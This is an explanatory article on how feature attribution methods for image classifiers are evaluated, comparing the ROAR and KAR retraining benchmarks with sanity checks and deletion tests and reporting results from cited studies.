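# Testing attribution methods: the ROAR and KAR retraining benchmarks compared with behavioural consistency tests

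## What is an attribution method, and why is it hard to check one?

An attribution method scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to a model's output. The model is usually a neural network, which computes its output from a very large number of learned weights, and reading those weights directly explains little. The standard example is an image classifier, which takes the pixel values of a photograph, scores each class on a fixed list ("husky", "wolf", "fire engine"), and picks the class with the highest score as the label. The attribution scores for one photograph, arranged in the same shape as the photograph, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map and usually displayed as a heatmap.

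Developers use attribution maps to debug a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan influenced a model's recommendation. Dozens of methods produce these maps, but they often give different results for the same image, and it is hard to tell which to trust.

### From a map to a mask

The smallest useful example is a linear model with two inputs, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also use for illustration. Think of it as a classifier for two-pixel images:

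$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose the trained weights are $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -3$, and the image is $x = (4, 1)$. The class score is 8 − 3 = 5. One reasonable map is the weights themselves, (2, −3), which show how fast the score changes as each pixel brightens. Another is the products of each weight and its pixel value, (8, −3), which add up to the score. In the products, a positive entry is evidence for the class and a negative entry is evidence against it. A map is called signed if it keeps this distinction and unsigned if it keeps only the size of each entry.

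Many tests use the scores only to rank the pixels. They take some fraction from the top of the ranking to make a mask, the pattern of removed and kept positions for that image. Here a 50 per cent mask removes a single pixel. Sorting the weights with their signs puts pixel 1 first, since 2 is larger than −3, but sorting them by size puts pixel 2 first, since 3 is larger than 2. The products put pixel 1 first under either rule. Setting pixel 1 to zero lowers the model's score from 5 to −3, while setting pixel 2 to zero raises it to 8.

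Both maps can be right, because they answer different questions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an investor whose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment of $100,000 plus 10 times a second investment of $1,000. The coefficients show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, while the products, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the final $115,000 came from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients local attributions and the products global attributions. The word "importance" covers both, so a dispute about which method is better may be a dispute about which question to ask.

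### The methods

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so attribution methods need a substitute. $S(x)$ denotes the score of the class in question.

The most direct attribution method is the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in pixel $i$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turned it into a saliency map for image classifiers. The map was unsigned because each pixel received the largest absolute value among its three colour channels, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, which gives the products in the toy example.

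Both break down where the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has already flattened out at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the actual input:

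$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change. The scores always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that, because of the multiplication by the pixel value, the map will never highlight a correctly classified black ball on a white background if black has the value 0.

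*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which changes how the gradient is calculated. Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards through the network, from the class score to the pixels. At each ReLU, Guided Backprop lets the signal through only if the ReLU was active for this image and the signal is positive. The resulting pictures are sharp. Individual pixels can still have negative values, because the last step multiplies the signal by the first layer's weights, but Guided Backprop has discarded so much negative signal by then that these values are hard to interpret as evidence against the class.

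Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works higher up in the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern and roughly preserves where in the image the pattern lies. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of a grid gives that grid's weight, and the attribution map is the weighted sum with its negative values set to zero:

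$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks in the original paper, and must be enlarged to the size of the photograph before being laid over it.

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are add-ons to some other method. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy, and takes the mean. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging; Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as an unpublished variant that was nonetheless the default in SmoothGrad's public code. VarGrad takes the variance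 of the noisy maps. If $g$ is the score of one pixel in one noisy copy and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over copies, then

$$\mathrm{SG} = \mathbb{E}[g], \qquad \mathrm{SG\text{-}SQ} = \mathbb{E}[g^2], \qquad \mathrm{VarGrad} = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[g])^2$$

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared coincide when the noisy scores average to zero, and Hooker and colleagues report that the two give similar maps for many images. In the two-pixel model they give different maps, because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy, so the variance is zero and VarGrad returns a blank map.

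| Method | Scores for the two-pixel example | Signed or unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3) | Signed, though often displayed as absolute values |
| Gradient times input | (8, −3) | Signed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (8, −3) | Signed |
| Guided Backprop | Undefined: the model has no ReLU | Signed in form; the signs are hard to interpret |
| Grad-CAM | Undefined: the model has no convolutional layer | No negative values |
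| SmoothGrad of the gradient | (2, −3) | Same as the underlying method |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | (4, 9) | Unsigned |
| VarGrad of the gradient | (0, 0) | Unsigned |

The sign of an attribution score is easy to misread. A negative gradient means only that brightening the pixel would lower the model's output score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a dark ball on a bright background, where the ball's pixels can have negative gradients even though they are what makes it a ball. Attribution maps can also lack negative values for different reasons. Grad-CAM discards negative evidence, whereas squaring turns strong negative evidence into a high attribution score.

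### Why there is no answer key

These methods are hard to grade because no amount of labelling can give us the correct map for each image. Hooker and colleagues point out that if we already knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Wang and colleagues add that the prediction is a single number, which can be divided among the many pixels in infinitely many ways.

Human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, rather than its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking annotators to mark the right pixels in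 advance does not help either, because they mark what the model should have used, and a faithful map of a wrong decision has to show what it did use.

Wang and colleagues describe how an attribution map can look sensible without showing why the model made its decision. Suppose a classifier labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow behind it. Guided Backprop tends to recover part of the input image whatever the reason for the decision, so its map may neatly outline the dog. A viewer would find this sensible and look for the cause of the error in the dog's face instead of the snow. Adebayo and colleagues made the same point by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model, and found that they looked strikingly alike.

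Judging maps by eye can also mislead in less obvious ways. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which seems sensible because the missing stroke is a good clue that the digit is a zero. Occlusion, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in the score, gave a more scattered map without this feature. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following the Occlusion ranking changed the score more for roughly the first 20 pixels, and following the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it more after that. Ancona and colleagues conclude that Occlusion better captures the effect of each pixel alone and Integrated Gradients the combined effect of many pixels, a difference nobody could have learned by looking at the maps.

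An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because the nicer-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights were random. Mistaking an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one could be harmful. In their example, a judge reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's real reasons. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in that case.

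An obvious alternative is a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the accuracy of the model being explained drops. But an image with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection, and added that no empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. They derived their method from axioms instead. Axioms establish a method's formal properties, but not whether its maps for a particular network are any good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

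### Benchmarks, consistency tests and looking at pictures

Researchers have built two kinds of proxy test. A quantitative benchmark ranks methods by a graded score. ROAR (Remove And Retrain) deletes the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy; KAR (Keep And Retrain) keeps those features and deletes the rest. A behavioural consistency test starts from a claim about how an explanation should respond to a known change, and the method passes or fails. For instance, if someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, an attribution map that depended on what the network had learned should change too.

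Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because an explanation simplifies the model, a determined search will always find a case where it is unfaithful, and finding one more such case teaches little. They therefore want to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task, or even for a particular region of inputs, instead of labelling it faithful or unfaithful. A benchmark score only partly does this, since it averages over a whole dataset and does not show which individual maps deserve trust.

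A pass-or-fail verdict is qualitative, but it can still rest on numbers. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps before and after randomisation with several similarity measures, and judgement is needed only to decide how much similarity is too much. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues used "qualitative evaluation" to mean something different, visual inspection. Lacking any ground truth, they looked through a random sample of 200 images and asked whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the maps for two objects in one picture differed. This inspection involves no controlled change to the model or the labels, and it favours maps that look plausible.

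The most common similarity measure in this work is rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which compares only the order of the scores. A value of 1 means that two maps rank the pixels identically, 0 that the rankings have no consistent relation, and −1 that one ranking is the reverse of the other. For example, a four-pixel map might have the scores (5, −4, 2, −1) and, after some change to the model, (−5, 4, −2, 1). The rank correlation between the two is −1 if researchers keep the signs but 1 if they take absolute values, because only the signs changed. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers treated the sign to interpret a report of "high similarity".

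A rank correlation with a reference map measures faithfulness only if the reference map is faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods with maps that they made by covering patches of the image and recording the change in score. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backprop. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but it shows only that Grad-CAM agrees somewhat better with another attribution method, and neither correlation is strong.

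Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually given in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If half the photographs in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, the class of an unseen photograph is uncertain by 1 bit. If some pixel is bright in every cat photograph and dark in every dog photograph, knowing its brightness removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between pixel and class is 1 bit. If the pixel matches the class only 90 per cent of the time (in both classes), the figure falls to about 0.53 bits. If the pixel is bright equally often for cats and dogs, it is 0. Unlike a correlation, mutual information is zero only when there is no statistical relation of any kind.

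Information about the class does not simply add up across features. Two pixels that are always identical may each carry 1 bit about the class but still only 1 bit together, so deleting either one loses no information. This redundancy is common in photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike.

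## How does ROAR work, and what did it find?

ROAR repairs an older test that deletes pixels and leaves the model as it was. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave this deletion test a general form. They divide an image into squares 9 pixels wide and rank the squares by an attribution map. They then overwrite the squares with random colours, starting from the top of the ranking, and after each square they record the model's score for the class it first predicted. If the map has found what the score depends on, the score should fall quickly. A map's grade is the average fall:

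$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image with $k$ squares overwritten, $f$ is the class score, $L$ is the total number of squares overwritten, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. Suppose the score starts at 10, and overwriting the first two squares lowers it to 6 and then 4. The grade is (0 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 3.3. A map whose first two squares lower the score only to 9 and then 7 gets (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.3.

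The test requires fairly little computation. Samek and colleagues ran it on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They overwrote the first 100 squares of each image (15.7 per cent of its area) with random colours, and repeated the process ten times to account for the randomness. Two configurations took about 36 hours on one workstation. They used a random ordering of the squares as the baseline. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, scored best on all three datasets; several of the researchers had helped to invent it. The gradient did worse than the random ordering on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier having been trained on a different collection, which made its gradients a poor guide on the SUN397 images.

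The same worry applies to the deletion test itself. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised it, but nobody had shown how large the effect could be.

Hooker and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using a standard image classifier called ResNet-50. The classifier is right 76.68 per cent of the time on clean images. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every image with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, slightly above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent.

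So the damaged images still held enough information to classify most of them correctly. Training on damaged images recovered 63 of the 76 points of accuracy that the original model lost. This split is rough, since the new model may have learned to use clues that the original ignored. But the recovery shows that the original model's drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much information the missing pixels held. When Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels in the order given by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop instead of at random, the original model still lost far more accuracy than a retrained one at every fraction they tried.

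### The procedure

ROAR therefore damages the training data in the same way as the test data. The version that Hooker and colleagues ran has the following steps.

1. Train a model on clean images. This is the original model, the one whose decisions the attribution maps explain.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image in both the training set and the test set, always for the class that the original model predicts.
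3. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores and replace the top fraction $t$ with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value across the dataset. Do this separately for $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.
4. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times from different random weights and average the results.
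6. Put the control rankings through the same process and compare.

Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, because removing the top-ranked pixels should take away what a classifier needs. Nobody knows in advance how far accuracy should fall when the most important 30 per cent of pixels are removed, so ROAR can only compare rankings with each other at the same $t$.

Step 4 is where ROAR departs from the deletion test. A patch of average colour may look to us like an absence, but to the original model it is simply an unfamiliar input, which can push the class scores in any direction. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if it has no statistical relation to the class and also occurs in the data that the model learned from. A model that has seen the same colour in damaged pictures of every class can learn to disregard it. (This deals with the colour, but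 not with where the coloured pixels lie, and the pattern they form can itself carry information about the class.)

Retrained accuracy is then a rough measure of how much information about the class remains in the altered images. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) treat the ROAR score as a proxy for $I(X'_t; Y)$, the mutual information between the altered image $X'_t$ and the class $Y$, because more remaining information generally allows higher accuracy. The original model affects the score only through the choice of pixels to delete.

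The two control rankings ignore the original model. One is random, and an attribution method that cannot beat it has identified informative pixels no better than chance. The other comes from the Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that scores each pixel by how sharply the brightness changes there. Many attribution maps pick out edges, and edges may well carry information about the class, so a map could do well for reasons unrelated to the model. Comparing a method with Sobel tests whether it chooses pixels to delete any better than an edge detector does.

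### A toy dataset where the answer is known

On photographs nobody can check whether ROAR puts the methods in the right order, so Hooker and colleagues first tried it on artificial data for which they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features and belongs to one of two classes:

$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

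The class depends only on the random number $z$. Only the first four of the 16 entries in the list $a$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. The other terms are noise. The number $\eta$ varies between examples and affects all 16 features in proportions fixed by the list $d$, while $\varepsilon$ is a small independent disturbance in each feature. The shared noise is roughly ten times as strong as the signal, but a simple linear model can still solve the task.

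The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features at the top and the four informative ones at the bottom. In a deletion test, the original model's accuracy drops fairly quickly as the uninformative features are removed, so the ranking looks respectable. ROAR exposes the ranking as bad, because accuracy does not drop until 12 of the 16 features (75 per cent) are gone and deletion reaches the informative ones.

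A version with three features shows what is going on. Let

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

The third feature holds no information about the class by itself, but a model can use it to cancel the noise. A model that computes $x_2 - x_3$ gets exactly $2z$ and is always right. If $x_3$ is then deleted by setting it to zero, the same model computes $2z + \eta$ and gives the wrong class whenever the noise is strong enough to flip the sign. If $z$ and $\eta$ both follow a standard normal distribution, its accuracy falls from 100 to about 85 per cent. A retrained model can compute $x_2 - x_1$ instead, which equals $z$, and is always right again because the remaining features still determine the class.

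However, the original model did use $x_3$, with a weight as large as the one it gave to $x_2$, so a map that scores $x_3$ highly is not wrong about that model. The "worst possible" ranking is the worst one for locating information about the class. The toy dataset shows that ROAR can correctly rank features by how much information they carry about the class, and that a deletion test can get this ranking badly wrong. It does not show that a faithful map should rank features this way.

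### What it costs

The main experiment, which Hooker and colleagues circulated in 2018 and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, was very large. It used ImageNet and two smaller collections: Birdsnap, which consists of photographs of birds, and Food-101, which consists of photographs of dishes. There were 18 estimators, their word for a way of scoring pixels, counting the SmoothGrad and VarGrad add-ons and the squared versions separately. Each one was due at five fractions, once with the top pixels removed (ROAR) and once with only the top pixels kept (KAR). The arithmetic is

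$$18 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 = 540 \text{ altered datasets}, \qquad 540 \times 5 = 2{,}700 \text{ training runs}$$

ROAR accounts for half of those runs, 1,350. Testing one new method on one dataset takes 25 runs, plus the runs for the controls.

The maps also take a lot of computation, because ROAR needs one for every training image, not just for a test sample. Song and colleagues, following the settings of Hooker and colleagues, use 25 steps for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. Combining the two methods takes 375 gradient calculations per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet, before any retraining starts.

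Later researchers have mostly worked with smaller images for this reason. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR for eight methods at five fractions with three runs each. These 120 runs would be too many for ImageNet, so the experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

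Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, propose a way to make the process about 100 times faster. They start from the original model's weights and train only the last layer, using a tenth of the images for a tenth of the usual time. This also changes the test, because a model with most of its layers frozen is less able to learn from whatever information the deletion left behind.

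### The results on ImageNet

The table gives retrained models' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, after the top-ranked pixels are removed. With no pixels removed, accuracy is 76.68%.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Sobel edges (control) | 72.89 | 71.94 | 71.61 | 70.56 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
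| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.72 | 72.03 | 71.68 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.91 | 71.18 | 71.48 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 69.35 | 60.28 | 41.55 | 29.45 | 11.09 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients | 70.76 | 65.71 | 58.34 | 43.71 | 29.41 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backprop | 69.74 | 60.56 | 52.21 | 34.98 | 15.53 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |
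| VarGrad of Integrated Gradients | 70.87 | 65.56 | 57.49 | 45.80 | 25.25 |
| VarGrad of Guided Backprop | 69.67 | 60.94 | 47.39 | 35.68 | 14.93 |

In the random row, a model that sees one pixel in ten, chosen at random, loses only 13 points of accuracy. With one pixel in a hundred, it still reaches 45.40 per cent. Hooker and colleagues take this as a sign that photographs are highly redundant.

The next few rows contain the result that made ROAR famous. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, accuracy is 66.75 per cent when the gradient ranks the pixels, 68.20 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 70.38 per cent with Guided Backprop. All three figures are higher than those for random removal and the edge filter, so deleting the pixels that these methods rank highest did less harm than deleting pixels at random. The differences are too large to be chance variation in training, since accuracy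 after random removal varied by only about 0.13 points over five runs.

Hooker and colleagues write that the three methods did worse than random at every fraction of pixels removed. Their figures show one small exception at 10 per cent, where Guided Backprop does slightly better than random on all three datasets (72.29 against 72.65 on ImageNet). On ImageNet, all three methods are within about half a point of random at that fraction, and the gap widens as more pixels are removed.

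The gap is wider still on the other two datasets. On Birdsnap, removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random leaves 38.12 per cent accuracy, while removing the 90 per cent ranked highest by the gradient leaves 56.08, by Guided Backprop 59.76 and by Integrated Gradients 60.30. The strangest result comes from ordinary SmoothGrad on Food-101. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and when the 90 per cent of pixels it ranks highest are removed, a retrained model still scores 83.14 per cent, compared with 84.54 on the unaltered images. The tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest was therefore enough for nearly the same accuracy as the whole photograph.

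Maps that do consistently worse than the random control must somehow be systematically leaving informative pixels in the image more often than chance would. A ranking that was only noise would delete scattered pixels without any pattern and tie with the control. These maps are therefore related to the information in the image, though not in a way that scores well on ROAR.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gave the best results in the table. Applied to the gradient, they reduced accuracy to 11.09 and 10.41 per cent respectively, more than 50 points below random removal. They beat both controls at every fraction on all three datasets. The best underlying method to combine them with varied by dataset. At 90 per cent removed, the gradient gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and Food-101, while Guided Backprop gave the lowest on Birdsnap, at about 5.2 per cent with either add-on.

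### Squaring, averaging and what remained unexplained

SmoothGrad-Squared combines squaring with averaging over noisy copies. A workshop version of the study, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), separates the two for the gradient. These are the accuracies on ImageNet with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, averaged over three runs, against 63.71 for random removal:

| | Scores not squared | Scores squared |
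|---|---|---|
| One map | 67.76 | 62.31 |
| Average over noisy copies | 70.29 | 10.79 |

Averaging alone makes the gradient's result worse, even though it takes more computation and produces cleaner-looking maps. Squaring alone improves the result just enough to beat the random baseline. Combining the two lowers accuracy by more than 50 points, far more than either does alone.

Squaring gives a small gain because it changes the order of the scores, which is all that ROAR uses. It ranks pixels in the same order as their absolute values would. A pixel with a score of −5 would otherwise be at the bottom of the ranking and be kept, but after squaring it ranks equal to a pixel with a score of 5. Hooker and colleagues conclude that for these methods the size of a score may indicate importance better than its sign does. Squaring helped Guided Backprop most, lowering its retrained accuracy by a further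 8.43 points when 90 per cent of pixels were removed.

An example with two pixels and four noisy copies of an image shows how the combination could do so much more. Suppose the gradient at pixel A is 4, −4, 0 and 0 in the four copies, while the gradient at pixel B is 1 in every copy. Suppose also that removing A would lower a classifier's accuracy more than removing B.

- A single gradient ranks A first in one copy out of four.
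- A single squared gradient ranks A first in two copies out of four.
- The plain average is 0 for A and 1 for B, so SmoothGrad always ranks B first.
- The average of the squares is 8 for A and 1 for B, so SmoothGrad-Squared always ranks A first. VarGrad does too, with 8 against 0.

This reproduces the order in the table, from plain averaging at the bottom to averaged squares at the top. But the example assumes that the pixel with the wildly fluctuating gradient is the one that matters, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why that should hold in real photographs. They noted a separate finding that VarGrad's ranking is independent of the gradient, which makes its success harder to attribute to the underlying method. They left the gap between the different kinds of averaging to future research.

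A second puzzle is why the three plain methods perform so similarly when they rest on quite different ideas. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the best and worst of them are only about 3.6 points apart on ImageNet, 4.2 on Birdsnap and 5.2 on Food-101. In the published conference reviews of the paper by Hooker and colleagues, one reviewer complained that it did not explain why these methods were so hard to tell apart, or what distinguished the two successful add-ons beyond remarking that they capture whole objects. The reviewer asked whether ROAR simply favoured coarse maps over fine-grained ones. Another reviewer asked for a test of Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by construction, but the published results do not include it.

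### A result that replicates but is disputed

Later studies have reproduced the poor scores. In 2025, Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment on three small image datasets with three networks. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again did worse than random when 90 per cent of the pixels were removed. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports no loss of accuracy for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed.

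Cai and colleagues blame the test for the poor results of popular attribution methods, whereas the natural conclusion in 2019 was that the methods do not work. They argue that pixels with large negative scores remain after the deletion and still carry information about the class. They also found that the ranking of the methods was unstable, with Integrated Gradients the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another.

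The sweeping version of the 2019 conclusion was never well supported. It rests on three methods, and Hooker and colleagues warned in the workshop version that Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients should not be taken as representative of their families. When others included Grad-CAM, it was among the best methods in both of the CIFAR-10 experiments, although the 2021 paper attributes part of its lead to the smoothness of its maps.

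Opinion on the benchmark remains divided. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts ROAR and KAR among the more defensible criteria of faithfulness because they explicitly control for the shift between training and test data. This is a fair description of retraining, and the figures of 0.5 and 63.53 per cent show why that control matters. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also describes retraining as useful but points out that it does not directly assess the original explanation of any particular image.

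The choice of control matters as well. Song and colleagues compared two rankings on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, neither of which used the model at all. One removed scattered random pixels, as in the original experiment. The other removed a single rectangle of the same total area, placed at random:

| Removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
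| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

With 90 per cent of the image removed, the rectangle leaves 5.33 per cent accuracy and the scattered pixels leave 61.95 per cent, though neither uses any information about the model. A method can therefore lead scattered pixels by 50 points without using such information, and Hooker and colleagues had no control that would have revealed this. Their best figure on Birdsnap, about 5.2 per cent, is very close to the rectangle's, but the datasets and training differ, so this does not prove that VarGrad is no better than a rectangle.

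## What does KAR measure, and why does it rank methods differently from ROAR?

Hooker and colleagues report a second benchmark, KAR (Keep And Retrain), in their appendix. It uses the same attribution maps, fill colour and retraining as ROAR, but it keeps the top-ranked fraction of each image and deletes the rest. Higher accuracy is better, because a good ranking should put enough information at the top for a new model to recognise the class.

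KAR at 10 per cent and ROAR at 90 per cent both leave a tenth of the pixels in place, but KAR leaves the top-ranked tenth and ROAR the bottom-ranked tenth. This makes no difference for a random ranking, and the two accuracies on ImageNet are almost identical, at 63.60 and 63.53 per cent.

### Enough information, or all of it

High accuracy under KAR means that the top-ranked pixels are enough to identify the class. Accuracy under ROAR is low only if the top-ranked pixels include every usable copy of that information, because otherwise the retrained model can use the copies that remain. Suppose an image has three pixels. Two are identical, and either one is enough to identify the class, while the third is noise. A ranking that puts one of the identical pixels first and the other last gets a perfect KAR score, because the first pixel is sufficient. Its ROAR score is as bad as possible, because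 accuracy stays at 100 per cent until the last pixel is removed.

A method can also do well on ROAR and badly on KAR. Suppose the class is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is bright and 0 otherwise, and each pixel is bright half the time, independently of the other. If either pixel is deleted, a retrained model can only guess, which is a perfect ROAR result. The model also has to guess when that pixel is the only one kept, which is the worst possible KAR result.

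Cai and colleagues, who use the name KEAR for KAR, relate the difference between KAR and ROAR to what the original model learned. A map can do well on ROAR only if it finds all the features relevant to the task, including any that the model never learned to use. A faithful map shouldn't highlight those features, so it can score worse on ROAR because of what the model failed to learn. To do well on KAR, a map needs only to rank useful features highly.

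Mistakes near the top of a ranking also affect ROAR and KAR differently. Suppose a map ranks the informative half of an image first, but puts the best pixels last within that half. Once ROAR has removed the whole half, the order within it no longer matters. The mistake could show only when ROAR removes smaller fractions, where redundancy tends to hide it. On ImageNet, removing the top 10 per cent left accuracy between 69.24 and 73.17 per cent for good and bad rankings alike. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) argue in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* that ROAR therefore cannot separate the top 1 per cent of pixels from the top 10 per cent, whereas KAR tests the top of the ranking directly. They recommend using both benchmarks.

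In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020) used only a version of KAR. Their method builds on LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input, and combines many of these fits into one importance score per feature. The researchers ranked features by the absolute value of their scores, deleted the lowest-ranked ones from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and retrained. Deleting half the pixels by NormLIME's ranking did not reduce accuracy, and only one other method matched this result. Most of the others reduced accuracy by at least about a quarter of a percentage point.

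That lead is small, and the test is easy because MNIST digits fit in a 20 by 20 box inside a 28 by 28 image, which leaves about half the pixels nearly always blank. NormLIME had a clearer lead when the researchers ranked the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer instead of pixels. Deleting 30 per cent of those outputs raised accuracy from 99.06 to 99.31 per cent, and deleting 80 per cent did not lower it. Ahern and colleagues say they retrain to learn how important the deleted features are to the prediction, not how much one trained model relies on them. That is a reasonable aim for choosing features, but it differs from explaining that one model.

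### The reversal on Birdsnap

KAR and ROAR results disagree sharply on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs, even though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls KAR the dual of ROAR, which suggests that a good map should do well on both. Accuracy on clean images is 66.65 per cent, and each figure below comes from models given only a tenth of the pixels.

| Ranking | Top 10% kept (KAR, higher is better) | Top 90% removed (ROAR, lower is better) |
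|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edges (control) | 44.81 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 62.59 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad of Guided Backprop | 52.86 | 47.71 |
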